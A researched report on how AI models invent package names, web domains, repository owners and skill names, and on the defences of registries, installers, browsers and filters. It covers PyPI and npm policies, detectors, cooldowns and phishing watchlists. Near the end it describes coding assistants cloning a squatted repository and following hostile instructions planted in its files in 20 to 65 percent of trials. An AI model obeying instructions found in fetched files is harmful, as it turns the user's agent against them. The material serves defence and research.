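Every rule of this kind sometimes blocks a legitimate name. One programmer wrote a small search tool called multisearch and learned only when uploading it that PyPI considered the name too similar to another. A reply in *Package name "too similar" to an existing project* suggests that the other name was multi-search. PyPI offers no way to test a name in advance, so an author may have to rename a finished project or give the package a different name from the command that users type.

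Registries sometimes refuse names that no package has ever used. This happened to members of an Apache software project, one of whom could only guess, in the *PEP 752* discussion of reserved prefixes, that somebody had reserved the name. When npm rejects a name, it suggests publishing under the author's own scope, an option PyPI doesn't have. Someone whose package is rejected as json-stream can therefore still publish it on npm with a prefix.

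Banning hallucinated names could be especially annoying because models tend to invent sensible names that a real author might want. Of the 24 names outside the shared list that people registered within six months of Churilov's test, 22 hold published packages that contain files. Churilov did not inspect the files, but some of the packages are probably ordinary software that a ban on every hallucinated name would have blocked.

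A ban on the 104 shared names would have done much less harm, blocking only one package in that time, which was empty. This count excludes authors whom the existing rules had already turned away, but it is still a good argument for banning the short list but not the long tail.

How an author can appeal depends on why the name was refused. If PyPI refused it for being too similar to an existing name, the author can file a request with PyPI's administrators. For pygim, one of them replied that they would "very likely" be able to release the name. The administrators can also lift their own bans. On npm, the author writes to the support team. In the text on the http placeholder, npm says it will "probably give it to you if you want it", but its notice for names that carried malware includes no such offer.

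Getting a name from another user is much harder. PyPI treats a project as abandoned only if its owner can't be reached, has released nothing for twelve months and shows no activity on the project's home page. The administrators try to contact the owner at least three times within six weeks. Someone who wants the name for a different project must also show that the new project already exists and is notable, that another name won't do, and that hardly anyone uses the old package. The Python Software Foundation's Packaging Workgroup has the final say and can make exceptions.

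PyPI's policy forbids reassigning a name if its owner can be reached and objects. A volunteer who registers a name defensively and answers email could therefore hold it indefinitely, unless PyPI removed the registration as squatting. Administrators can, however, lift a ban on a name whenever a good project needs it.

When PyPI hired its first support specialist in July 2024, appeals under PEP 541 were 16 months behind. *Dispatch from PyPI Land* (Maria, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the backlog was gone and a first response took about a week. Maria, the specialist, has also proposed better tools for requests that arise from the similarity rule.

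## Checks when a package is published or installed

After an attacker registers a hallucinated package name, the registry can still find the malware and remove the package, and the user's installer can block the download. Neither check requires knowing the name in advance.

### Scanning and quarantine on PyPI

PyPI publishes new packages immediately and looks for malware afterwards. By early 2026, people were creating 700 to 800 projects a day, about twice the 2025 average, according to PyPI's *Incident Report*. One full-time employee, Mike Fiedler, and a handful of volunteer administrators deal with them, according to *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* (Hopper, 2026).

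Outside security researchers do much of the searching for malware. They scan new uploads and report what they find through a priority channel. A scanner may compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known malware, or look for suspicious behaviour, such as downloading and running a program. Ordinary users can also report a project as malware.

An administrator then reviews the report. Since August 2024, administrators have been able to quarantine a project while they investigate, which hides it from installers without deleting it. A mistaken report therefore makes a legitimate project unavailable only temporarily. PyPI had quarantined about 140 projects by May 2026. Since 2025, it has also included a "quarantined" label in the data that installers read, so an installer can show the user why a package is unavailable (PyPI, 2025).

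Some researchers are "trusted reporters", whose reports carry extra weight and can trigger a quarantine before an administrator reviews them. PyPI used such a quarantine in early 2026 against malicious releases of telnyx, a popular package. In May, Hopper still listed automated quarantine among PyPI's plans, so PyPI was probably extending a system it already used in part.

In 2025 PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports. It handled 66 percent of them within four hours and 92 percent within a day, by PyPI's own count. Those times start when someone files a report, and the package may have been online for much longer. For telnyx and another popular package, litellm, PyPI published the whole sequence:

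| | litellm | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total time online | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

The automatic quarantine was the slower of the two. In both cases attackers had stolen the means to publish new versions of a real package, which had many users who could notice a problem. Users downloaded the bad litellm versions more than 119,000 times, and 13 users reported the project. A package under a hallucinated name may get only a few downloads a day, so its victims are less likely to report it and its discovery depends more on the scanners.

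Fiedler has proposed two further changes to PyPI. The first would lock each release seven days after publication, so that someone who broke into an author's account could not alter old versions. The second, PEP 694, would let authors upload a draft release and test it at a private address before publishing it. Hopper expects neither before 2027. The lock would do little against slopsquatting, because a squatter's package is usually malicious from the start. Drafts might help if PyPI scanned them before release, but the proposal as Hopper describes it is mainly a convenience for authors.

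### Why existence is the wrong test

The Python package tabula-py extracts tables from PDF files. Programmers install it as tabula-py but load it with `import tabula`. A programmer or agent who sees that line and then a missing-module error may well run `pip install tabula`. PyPI has a separate project with that name, so a check that the package exists will pass, and pip will install the wrong package.

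In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector with a second step for such cases. The detector first looks up each name on PyPI. If the name exists, a classifier (a program trained on labelled examples) classifies the package using ten features, including the name's length, its resemblance to a popular one, the number of maintainers and whether the project links to GitHub. They tested the detector on 300 handwritten programming requests, 105 of them designed to lead a model to invent something. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough for programmers to run on their own machines.

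The detector flagged 179 of the 823 package names it checked. Of those, 89 were missing from PyPI, and somebody had already registered the other 90. Raj and Sahu conclude that an existence check alone would have caught only half of the hallucinations.

The data do not fully support that conclusion. Of the 90 flags, 54 were for pil, faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage. These are the correct import names for well-known packages that have different install names, and the detector takes names from import lines. Many of the 54 flags may therefore be for correct code. Churilov withdrew a batch of supposedly hallucinated names because of the same problem. The detector has a table of 24 pairs of import and install names, but uses it only when a name is missing from PyPI. Raj and Sahu designed it this way so that an attacker who registers an import name cannot use the table to get past the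 classifier.

The study also didn't check whether the registered packages were hostile, poor imitations or small legitimate projects. It is good evidence that wrong names can pass an existence check, but it doesn't show that squatters already hold half of the names models invent. Churilov's figure for names registered within six months was about 1 percent.

Two features, the maintainer count and the GitHub link, supplied 82 percent of the classifier's signal, and a handwritten rule using only those two did just as well. Both features are weak because PyPI's public data lists no maintainers for most projects, so the rule penalizes honest authors, and an attacker can add a GitHub link in a minute. Raj and Sahu did not test the detector against attackers who tried to look respectable.

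When the detector flagged an answer, the system queried the model again and then queried a larger Llama model. This produced clean code for 228 of the 300 requests. The larger model failed in 71 of the 85 cases it received, often by inventing the same names as the smaller one.

### A probability instead of a verdict

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, prefer a detector that gives a probability, so that each user can decide how much risk to accept. Its input is a piece of Python code. It extracts the imported names, drops Python's built-in modules, translates 15 common import names into install names, and looks up the rest on PyPI. For packages that exist, it also reads the age, the number of releases, the author field and the description. Each finding has a starting probability that the import is hallucinated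 or hostile:

| Finding | Starting probability |
|---|---|
| Name missing, but one character away from a registered name | 99% |
| Name missing | 98% |
| Lookup failed | 50% |
| Registered in the last 180 days, with a single release | 40% |
| Registered in the last 180 days, with no author given | 30% |
| Registered in the last 180 days, with at most a one-word description | 25% |

If several findings apply, the detector uses the highest figure. The last three figures are the researchers' own judgement, and they give way quickly to evidence. The rule about missing authors, for instance, starts as if someone had already examined ten such packages and found three of them bad:

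probability = (3 + packages confirmed bad) / (10 + all packages examined)

If a reviewer clears one flagged package, the probability falls to 3/11, or 27 percent. If the reviewer clears 20 and finds no bad ones, it falls to 3/30, or 10 percent.

Hillah and colleagues tried the detector on 1,734 code samples from six models. Two thirds of the samples answered ordinary programming tasks, and none of those imported a missing package. Churilov's much higher rates come from different questions, whereas these tasks mostly called for well-known libraries, which models rarely get wrong. All 244 samples with a missing package came from requests that named an obscure or invented library.

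Using only the lookup, the detector flagged 225 samples, 215 of them correctly, for a precision of 95.6 percent. It caught 88.1 percent of the 244 bad samples, a measure called recall. Adding the information about age and authorship produced ten more flags, all of which counted as errors, so precision fell to 91.5 percent and recall did not change.

The ten flags concerned two packages, pyzenith and chartcraft. Both were recent and listed no author. The test requests had named them, so the models had not invented them, and Hillah and colleagues accept that both may be legitimate young projects. Pyzenith already had 18 releases. Each package scored 30 percent, so a system that blocks anything above 50 percent would let it through, but the score could prompt a person to check it.

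These error rates don't cover packages registered by squatters, which matter most once attackers are active. The test counted every registered name as real, so it would have scored correctly flagging a squatter's package as a mistake, and how often the detector would catch one is unknown.

### Waiting periods

Age is the hardest of these signals to fake, because an attacker can write a convincing description but can't backdate an upload to PyPI. A waiting period, or "dependency cooldown", uses age alone. The installer ignores every release younger than a set number of days, which gives scanners and administrators time to find and remove the bad ones.

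PyPI recommends this waiting period and gives three days as an example. Users of uv, a newer alternative to pip, can set the wait once for everything they install. Pip 26.0 accepts only a fixed cut-off date, but PyPI announced that version 26.1, due in April 2026, would accept a waiting period. In both programs, users have to turn the wait on themselves.

A seven-day wait stops an attack completely if the registry removes the package within a week. Otherwise it only delays the first victims. Suppose a hallucinated name brings an attacker four downloads a day, the most that Eriksen's react-codeshift was getting once the first rush had passed, and compare that with litellm:

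| Malicious package | Time online | Downloads without a wait | Downloads if everyone waits seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| litellm releases | 2 h 32 min | over 119,000 | 0 |
| Hallucinated name, found early | 3 days | 12 | 0 |
| Hallucinated name, found late | 30 days | 120 | 92 |

Malicious packages could realistically go undiscovered until after the waiting period. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, reports on attackers who have published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. A one-week wait would not have prevented installs of any that stayed up longer than that.

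Squatters can also wait before they attack. Someone who hijacks a popular package has to act before its owner notices, but a model may keep recommending a hallucinated name for as long as people use that model. If the squatter publishes a harmless version first and adds malware in a later release, the waiting period still helps, because it applies to each new release and the installer uses the older one in the meantime. It doesn't help if the package downloads its harmful part from the attacker's own server, because the attacker can then switch the malware on without publishing a new release.

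The table assumes that the registry removes malware just as fast when everybody waits. One objection is that people who wait are relying on someone else to install the package first and be harmed by it. If nobody installed it early, the malware might go undiscovered until the week was over.

The usual reply is that scanners find most malware, and they examine new uploads whether or not anyone installs them. This is plausible for new packages, which get little attention from users anyway. It's less convincing for hijacked packages, since concerned users filed litellm's 13 reports. A universal wait might well have delayed those reports by hours or days, but the malware would have reached waiting users only if it had gone unnoticed for a whole week.

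Waiting also delays urgent security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update a project's packages automatically, skip the wait for security updates by default. Users can also override the wait for a single package. This override is risky when an agent can use it, because the agent could apply it to a package name it had just made up.

PyPI also advises programmers to keep a lock file, a record of the exact versions a project uses and their fingerprints. A lock file would have protected litellm's existing users, who took the latest version in nearly half of their installs. But it can't correct a wrong package name on the first install, and would record the squatter's package as the right one.

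### The August 2026 npm campaign

In early August 2026 an attacker flooded npm with malicious packages. When a program imported one of them, hidden code downloaded a second program that could give the attacker control of the machine. The Hacker News (2026) counted nearly 800 packages and called the malware WEL1DROPPER. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* lists 789, and CloudSEK, which searched for longer, counted 993.

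Automated monitoring found the campaign early. CloudSEK's system picked up the first ten packages before the main wave, which came between 4 and 6 August (Loupia, 2026, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*). Amazon's scanner had identified one of the packages by 09:00 UTC on 5 August, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-12255* (2026), an entry in a public malware database. That afternoon, the scanner identified the package that OpenSourceMalware used as its main example (OSV, 2026, *MAL-2026-12572*). CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised anyone.

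The attacker had tried to make scanning harder. In the later packages, every copy was slightly different, so no two shared a fingerprint, and the code assembled its download addresses from fragments so that a text search would miss them. CloudSEK instead searched 190,045 stored npm packages for the typical file layout and pieces of the addresses, then reassembled the fragments to confirm each match. The search found 187 packages that were new to the investigation.

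Removing the packages went less well. npm took down nine of the first ten on 1 August, but the attacker was publishing again about 25 hours later. By 3 August, three of the nine names carried malware again, so npm can't have reserved them with placeholders. The attacker published nearly every package from a separate throwaway account, so, as Sonatype points out, npm may have to find, review and remove each one individually while the attacker generates more.

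It is unclear how long the main wave stayed online. GitHub dated its advisory for one package six hours after Amazon's record. For another package, in OSV's *MAL-2026-12276* (2026), the gap was 20 days. These are the dates of the records and advisories, and npm may have removed the packages sooner.

The names were almost certainly not hallucinations, although OpenSourceMalware blamed "AI Slopsquatting" in its headline and Loupia blamed AI hallucinations. CloudSEK matched 850 of the 993 names to internal software at T-Bank, a Russian bank formerly called Tinkoff. The recurring "bnpl" stands for the bank's buy-now-pay-later service, and "bigops" for in-house tools. Some names contain service paths that would be hard to guess, such as sme.rko.conversionpayments.web. The downloaded program also looked for the bank's internal servers before it contacted the attacker's.

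This is dependency confusion, an attack in which someone publishes a package on a public registry under the name of a company's private one. A badly configured machine inside the company may then install the public package instead. Microsoft (2026) described 33 such npm packages in May. The attacker in August needed a list of the bank's package names but did not depend on a model making mistakes.

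The campaign is still a fair test of the checks, because a squatter's package would look much the same. An existence check would have passed every package. The high version numbers, often above 20 or 30, made new packages look mature, but the upload dates showed that they were new. A seven-day wait would have blocked every package that npm removed within a week, including those nine on 1 August, and any scanner that analysed how code behaved had a good chance of catching the rest.

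## Web domains, browsers and address filters

AI models invent web addresses as well as package names. A phantom domain is an unregistered web domain that a model presents as real, for instance as the address of a bank's login page. An attacker can register it, put up a copy of the bank's site and wait for people or agents to visit. Phantom domains are harder to defend against than invented package names on PyPI or npm, because no single organization hands out domain names and most filters rely on a site's history.

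### Why new domains get through

In the address login.example.com/account, the owner has registered only example.com. The owner can put anything in front of it (here the subdomain "login") or after the slash (the path "account") without asking anyone. If a model invents a subdomain or path on a company's real domain, the user normally gets an error. A stranger can register the domain only if the model invented that too.

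A buyer orders a domain from a registrar, a shop for domain names. The registrar passes the order to the registry that runs the domain's ending, such as .com or .top, and the registry adds the name to its central list. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) notes that domains under some endings cost as little as $1 and that some registrars barely check who is buying. There are more than a thousand endings, and banning a name under one does not block it under the others.

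Most filters compare an address with a blocklist of reported sites, or with a reputation score that builds up as people use the site. A newly registered domain has no reports and no score. Lim and colleagues studied 690,502 phishing domains and found that attackers had registered two thirds of them for phishing. Those domains took a median of 16.3 days from registration to appear on a blocklist, though some may have sat unused for part of that time. Phishing domains stayed reachable for another 11.5 days on average after they were listed.

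Most of the danger comes from new domains. *MANTIS* (2025), which describes a system for predicting malicious domains, reports that 75.8 percent of those the system found were less than a month old.

### Netcraft's login test

In 2025 Netcraft, a company that finds phishing sites and gets them taken down, asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using ordinary questions that a user might ask after losing a bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the models gave 131 different hostnames (addresses without the path), which fell under 97 domains. The brands owned 64 of these domains, unrelated businesses owned five, and 28 were unregistered, parked (showing only a holding page) or empty. The report says that the brands did not control 34 percent of the hostnames, but that figure is the percentage of domains.

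An attacker could not have registered all 28, because a parked domain already has an owner. The test also counted each domain once, however often the models gave it, so it doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could land on a site the brand doesn't own. A model that gave the right address 99 times and a wrong one once would score 50 percent on this measure.

In Netcraft's best-known example, the AI search engine Perplexity sent a user who wanted to log in to Wells Fargo to a fake page on Google Sites, a free hosting service. No list of phantom domains would have included that page, because it already existed on a domain belonging to Google.

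Programming questions produce fewer bad domains. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) tested four older models. For most of them, about 2 to 4 percent of the domains in their code were invented or had lapsed. One was camanjs.com, the former home of a package that people still downloaded 433 times a week. The domain's owner had let it expire, so anyone could buy it.

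The four models rarely produced the same bad domain, with an average overlap of only 0.70 percent. Their overlap on invented package names was just as low, whereas Churilov's newer models shared 104 names. If phantom domains still differ this much between models, a defender who queries only one or two models will miss most of the domains the others invent.

### The Unit 42 study

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a much larger test in 2026. It covered 913 brands in fields such as finance, health care, logistics and gambling. A program collected information on each brand's products and portals, wrote realistic questions about them and discarded near-duplicates. This left 685,339 prompts, or about 750 per brand.

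Many of the prompts exploited known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to go along with a false premise. For example, a model asked for the address of a nonexistent portal may well supply one. Such prompts are a sensible way to collect phantom domains, but they probably produce higher error rates than ordinary users would see.

Unit 42 does not name its two models. Both were small, cheap versions of larger ones, released in April and June 2025. It ran them at three levels of randomness and collected 2.1 million different addresses:

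| Result | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already flagged as malicious | 13,229 | 0.61% |
| High risk, such as parked pages | 41,313 | 1.90% |
| Led nowhere | 809,455 | 37.28% |

Producing the 13,229 malicious addresses was a serious fault in the models. The addresses led to sites that existed, so they weren't phantom domains. Threat databases already listed these sites, so a filter using the same data would have stopped the user from reaching them.

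Of the addresses the April model gave, 44.6 percent did not work, compared with 27.5 percent for the June model. Reducing the randomness helped only a little, lowering the share from 43 percent at the highest setting to 35 percent at the lowest.

### From prediction to block

Unit 42 turned the dead addresses into a watchlist, which works in five steps:

1. **Predict.** The models answer the prompts. As with package names, a domain gets higher priority if several models agree on it. It also does if it keeps coming up when randomness is low.
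2. **Store.** A program reduces each dead address to its domain and checks whether anyone has registered it. If nobody has, the domain goes on the list.
3. **Watch new registrations.** The program compares the list with a feed of newly registered domains. For general endings such as .com, the registries' lists are available about once a day, according to Lim and colleagues, while access to country endings varies.
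4. **Inspect.** When a listed domain appears in the feed, software examines the page and compares the registrar, owner and servers with those the brand normally uses. If the brand registered the domain itself, it comes off the list.
5. **Block.** If the page or its ownership looks malicious, the filter blocks the domain.

The lead time runs from the prediction to the attacker's registration. Unit 42 reports lead times of 18 to 51 days and describes six cases, without giving the full domain names:

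| Imitated brand | Lead time |
|---|---|
| National postal service | 51 days |
| Sports betting operator | 45 days |
| Second sports betting operator | 40 days |
| Regional European bank | 35 days |
| A postal service's online marketplace | 23 days |
| Large bank in the United Arab Emirates | None (registered 11 months before the prediction) |

In the marketplace case, the models produced 13 addresses on the same unregistered domain on 8 March 2026. An attacker registered it on 31 March and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected card details and identity documents. The attacker's control panel, named Montana, also let an operator pass on victims' one-time passwords by hand. Unit 42 noticed the registration the same day. It recovered the attacker's files from the server and found a folder left by the AI coding assistant that the attacker had used to build the site.

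The other postal case began on 18 February, when the models invented an administration page on a domain ending in "post-app.com". On 10 April an attacker registered that domain and used it to offer a malicious Android app. The attacker's page copied the postal service's exact brand colour and claimed a 4.8-star rating and more than two million users. Unit 42 detected this case within hours.

None of the six cases has a lead time of 18 days. Unit 42's closing list of malicious domains includes one more, ending in "benefitsportal.com", without a lead time. That may be the missing case.

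The 51-day lead time gave no protection until the attacker registered the domain, because before then there was no site to block. After registration, Unit 42 inspected the site within hours instead of waiting for someone to report it. Compared with the median of 16.3 days in Lim and colleagues' data, that saves about two weeks. But phishing domains aimed at the US Postal Service reached blocklists in 1.4 days, so the gain for a heavily imitated postal service may be closer to one day.

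### Are there really 250,000 phantom domains?

Unit 42's headline figure is about 250,000 unregistered domains that attackers could claim. It also sorts the 809,455 dead addresses by what the model got wrong:

| Invented part | Share of dead addresses |
|---|---|
| Only the path, on a registered domain | 49.7% |
| The subdomain, on a registered domain | 39.5% |
| The domain itself | 10.8% |

The last row comes to about 87,630 addresses. By these definitions, only those addresses have an unregistered domain, and 87,630 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains.

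The most likely explanation is that Unit 42 sorted the addresses by their form. The postal example began with "admin.", so a program might have counted it as an invented subdomain even though nobody had registered the parent domain. If this happened often, the 250,000 figure could be right and the descriptions in the table wrong. Unit 42 also says it identified dead addresses through domain name system lookups, which don't include the path, so an address with a wrong path on a working domain shouldn't have been identified as dead. This also suggests that the categories are unreliable.

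Unit 42 may have found anywhere from tens of thousands to 250,000 phantom domains, and it hasn't explained the difference. The lower count would put about 4 percent of all the addresses on unregistered domains, which is in line with Li and Gao's results. Unit 42 also doesn't say how many of the domains came up repeatedly, and a domain that a model gave only once in 685,339 prompts is of little use to an attacker.

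### Did the attackers ask a model?

Attackers registered five of the six domains after Unit 42 had predicted them. Unit 42 takes this as evidence that criminals are already exploiting domain names that models invent, but a matching name is weak evidence, because phishers have long added words like "login" or "business" to brand names, and models trained on human writing do the same.

In the case of the bank in the Emirates, the attacker registered the domain on 1 April 2025, at least two months before the June model was released and probably before the April one was. These models can't plausibly have supplied the idea, yet Unit 42's system later produced the same name. Unit 42 describes this as two parties independently arriving at an inevitable name. The same could be true of the other five cases.

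The number of malicious registrations also makes coincidences likely. CircleID's *Cybercriminals Are Driving Significant Domain Name Market Demand* estimates that criminals created about 16.8 million domains in 2025. A watchlist of 250,000 plausible combinations of brands and words would match some of them by chance. Unit 42 does not report comparing its watchlist with one of the same length made by adding common words to the 913 brand names without a model. If that second list caught as many attacks, the models would have contributed nothing.

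In the marketplace case, the coding assistant's folder shows that the attacker used AI to write the site, but not how the attacker chose the domain. The prompts that Unit 42 published for this case were requests for a payment test system, an administration panel and a billing page. A programmer or employee might want the first two, but the fake site targeted shoppers. Unit 42 doesn't identify any victim who reached the site by following a model's answer.

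A watchlist that catches a phishing site on its first day is useful to the defender even if the attacker did not get the idea from a model. But Palo Alto Networks sells this defence, and there are few published successes. Unit 42 does not say how many watched domains turned out to be harmless once registered, so the false positive rate is unknown.

### What browsers do

Google's Safe Browsing is the blocklist built into Chrome. Chrome used to keep a copy on the user's device and update it every 30 to 60 minutes. Google found that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so since March 2024 Chrome has checked addresses against the list on Google's servers as the user opens them. In *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, Li and Bawa (2024) expected this to block 25 percent more phishing attempts.

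The faster check removes the delay in delivering the list, but Google still has to find the site first. *MANTIS* compared its predictions with Safe Browsing on samples of 1,000 domains. Of the domains Google had not already flagged, it flagged only 12 percent within two months. Some of the predictions may have been wrong, but the gap is large.

Chrome also warns about addresses that resemble other addresses, which requires no history. It compares the domain with popular sites and with sites the user has visited, and may ask "Did you mean ...?" and suggest the real one. Chromium's *“Lookalike” Warnings in Google Chrome* gives examples such as goog0le.com and google.com.example.com. (Chromium is the open-source project on which Chrome is based.)

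The check most relevant to phantom domains looks for a brand name combined with a suspicious word, as in google-login.com. The public code (Chromium, 2020) lists 50 brands and 13 words, including "account", "login", "secure" and "wallet". Chrome also checks for the names of sites that the user visits often enough. Of the six partly published domains in Unit 42's study, only one, for a betting site, visibly contains a listed word, "login". Chrome might have warned a regular customer of the betting site about that domain, but would probably not have warned users about the domains containing "post-app", "business" or "benefitsportal".

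A longer list of words would catch more phantom domains but also flag more legitimate sites. Chromium's programmers have run into this problem. Their code can detect a domain one letter away from one of the 500 most popular, but it only records the match because, according to a comment in the code, the method is "too noisy" for warnings. The code also exempts many common words, so that a site like super-best-fancy-hotels.com isn't treated as an imitation of hotels.com. Users can always click past a warning, which limits the damage from a mistake. An agent that fetches pages without a browser doesn't receive the warning.

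### Blocking everything new

Some companies use filters that block a domain simply because it is new, like the waiting periods for packages. Cisco's Umbrella, a service that checks domains before a computer connects to them, has a category for "newly seen domains". Blocking this category would stop many phantom domains on their first day, even if nobody had predicted them.

Filtering out new domains also blocks many legitimate ones. According to CircleID's figures, criminals registered at least 10 percent and probably 20 percent of the domains created in 2025. Even on the higher estimate, a filter that blocked every new domain would be wrong four times out of five. Cisco warns that blocking this category can cause disruption, and according to Cisco Umbrella's *DNS Security Categories* it is not among the three categories on by default.

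The filter also sometimes mislabels older domains as new, because Cisco works from a sample of its traffic and can overlook a quiet site for months. rkbeetle's *Domain Classified as "Newly Seen Domains" Days After Initially Seen* describes an administrator's angry client, who had registered a domain in November and used it without trouble for two days in January before Umbrella blocked it. Cisco has since rebuilt the system, promising fewer such errors and at least a 45 percent improvement in identifying domains that later turn out to be malicious.

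As with packages, an attacker can wait out an age filter. A watchlist has no time limit and picks out a small part of each day's new domains for inspection. The two would work well together, since a filter could let most new domains through and hold back only those on the watchlist until someone has checked them.

### Who uses lists of phantom domains?

The only clearly documented user is Palo Alto Networks. In *How AI Hallucinations Create New Security Risks for Users*, Singh, a product manager at the company, describes a watchlist of this kind in its paid Advanced URL Filtering service. The company delivers this protection through its firewalls and Prisma Access Browser, which it sells to businesses. Singh doesn't report how many visits the list has blocked. EBRAND, a brand protection company, also says its team catches phantom domains before criminals use them, but it makes this claim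 in marketing material and gives no results.

No mainstream consumer browser has documented using a list of phantom domains, which are domains invented by AI models. Chrome's public code for detecting lookalike domains contains no such list. Google could have added phantom domains to the Safe Browsing list on its servers, but it describes that as a list of known bad sites. There is also no documented case of a registrar refusing to sell a domain because a model had invented it.

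Several services come close. DNSFilter, a domain-name filter, sees its users' requests for domains that don't exist and estimates each domain's risk, so it can block some before anyone registers them. These requests resemble the failed installs in a package registry's log. They would include phantom domains that people or agents had tried to visit, although DNSFilter doesn't single those out. Cloudflare's *Brand Protection* watches new registrations for misspellings, lookalike letters and added words such as "service". It could catch many of the domains on Unit 42's list without querying a model.

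GlobalBlock, which 101domain resells, is the nearest equivalent of PyPI's list of prohibited names. It lets a brand owner stop others from registering the brand name at participating registries. Phantom domains often add a word to the brand name, and a block on the name alone would not cover those.

Registrars may also have to slow down bulk orders from untrusted buyers. Murphy (2026), in *ICANN rules could hamper agentic AI domain regs*, reports that ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, is in the early stages of developing a policy to do this. The policy might hinder someone who wanted thousands of phantom domains, but not an attacker who needs only one good name.

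### The cost of registering them all

A brand could also register its phantom domains before attackers do. Assuming $10 per domain per year, registering all 250,000 would cost $2.5 million a year, an average of about 274 domains and $2,740 for each of the 913 brands. That expense might be noticeable for a small credit union but hardly for a large bank. Smaller institutions also need the protection more, since Netcraft found that models did worse on regional banks and credit unions than on global brands.

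Most of this money would be wasted. If it had prevented the five attacks that Unit 42 predicted, it would have cost $500,000 per attack. Netcraft, which sells monitoring, says registering every variation is impractical because models will keep inventing new ones. The owner would also have to keep paying to renew each domain, since attackers can register a lapsed domain as easily as an unused one.

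A watchlist needs no registrations, so its costs are the model queries, the feed of new domains and the inspection of matches. At the average price Churilov paid per answer, running each of Unit 42's prompts on both models at all three settings would cost about $24,000, or 1 percent of the cost of a year's registrations. This estimate is rough because Churilov used different models and questions, and it excludes staff costs. Adding another 100,000 domains to the watchlist would cost almost nothing, compared with $1 million a year to register them.

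Registering a domain keeps it away from attackers, which protects everyone, including people and agents with no filter, whereas a watchlist protects only those whose filter uses it, unless its operator shares the findings or gets the site taken down. A brand could reasonably do both, registering the few domains that several models repeat and watching the rest. Registering ten domains for each of the 913 brands would cost $91,300 a year in total, and each brand could redirect its ten to its real login page.

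## Code repositories, agent skills and app stores

A user who asks an agent to "clone librepods" has named a real project but not its full address, so the agent has to supply the rest. If it guesses wrong, a stranger may be able to register the address it guessed. Code hosts and skill marketplaces can limit this risk by controlling who gets which name, as package registries do, but most of the rules that would help also hinder honest users.

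### From a loose request to an exact name

The real address of the librepods repository is kavishdevar/librepods. The first part is the owner's name, which few people remember. Unless the agent searches before it fetches anything, the model fills in the owner's name from memory.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent skill as a bundle built around a file of instructions called SKILL.md, to which the author can add scripts and reference documents. Anthropic published the format as an open specification in 2025, according to *SkillProbe* (2026). An agent first sees only a skill's name and description, and it loads the full instructions when the skill looks useful for the task. The skill then works with whatever permissions the agent already has, such as permission to run commands or edit files (*skills registry threat models*, 2026).

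ClawHub is the official skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. Each skill has a display name for people, such as "DuckDuckGo Web Search", and a short name for the installer, such as ddg-web-search. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the agent has to work out the short name.

If an attacker has registered the wrong name, an agent that uses it downloads the attacker's files. Agents read the files they fetch and may follow instructions in them, so ordinary text may be enough for an attack, whereas an attack through a package needs code that runs.

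### Wrong owners on GitHub

Spira and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and Intuit published tests of both kinds of error in July 2026. For GitHub, they chose ten trending repositories created in 2025 and asked six models 100 times each for the command to copy each one. On average, 92.4 percent of the answers had the wrong owner, compared with 0.9 percent for five famous repositories from 2013 to 2018.

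The 92.4 percent is a share of answers, although the paper describes it in one place as a share of repositories. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a new repository, the model never gave the right owner. Spira and colleagues think the models hadn't seen these projects in training, which fits the results for the old ones. A model's memory is weakest for trending projects, so the error rate for everyday requests is probably much lower, but an attacker would choose trending projects, as the study did.

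Most of the wrong answers are useless to an attacker. Only 27 percent of all the answers gave an owner name that nobody had registered. Many of the rest pointed to existing but unrelated accounts, and some contained a placeholder such as "username". The easiest error to exploit is to give the project's name as the owner's name, as in librepods/librepods. All six models made this error, and an attacker can predict it without querying any of them.

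Spira and colleagues registered the account librepods and put a harmless copy of the project there. They asked six coding assistants to clone librepods, in sets of 20 trials, and the assistants fetched the copy in 7 to 20 of the trials in each set. When the files also contained hostile test instructions, the assistants fetched the files and carried out the instructions in 20 to 65 percent of trials. Spira and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they added these instructions only to copies on their own machine, but elsewhere they describe briefly placing them in the public repository.

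### Wrong names on ClawHub

The second most downloaded skill on ClawHub was skill-vetter, with 212,000 installs. Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw to "install skill vetter" ten times with each of four models. In 38 of the 40 attempts, OpenClaw tried to install "vetter", a name nobody had registered. In the other two, it chose an existing skill other than skill-vetter.

They then tried 14 skills, ten times each, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. Of these 140 attempts, 127 resolved to an unregistered name and 13 to the right skill. Some examples:

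| Skill requested | Real short name | Wrong name | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill vetter | skill-vetter | vetter | 10 of 10 |
| DuckDuckGo Web Search | ddg-web-search | duckduckgo-web-search | 10 of 10 |
| my life feed | myfeed | life-feed | 10 of 10 |
| Scientify | install-scientify | scientify | 7 of 10 |
| setup automatik | setup-automatik | automatik | 2 of 10 |

Spira and colleagues picked these skills because their names contained a word that agents tend to drop, or because the display name and short name differed. The skills were not a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that nine in ten ClawHub installs go wrong. The samples were small because the team ran every trial by hand, with a fresh assistant each time.

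For these trials, the researchers registered the wrong names and filled them with copies of the real skills, so that anyone who installed one would get the functions they expected. They removed the copies at the end. This was responsible, but it left ClawHub's malware scanning untested.

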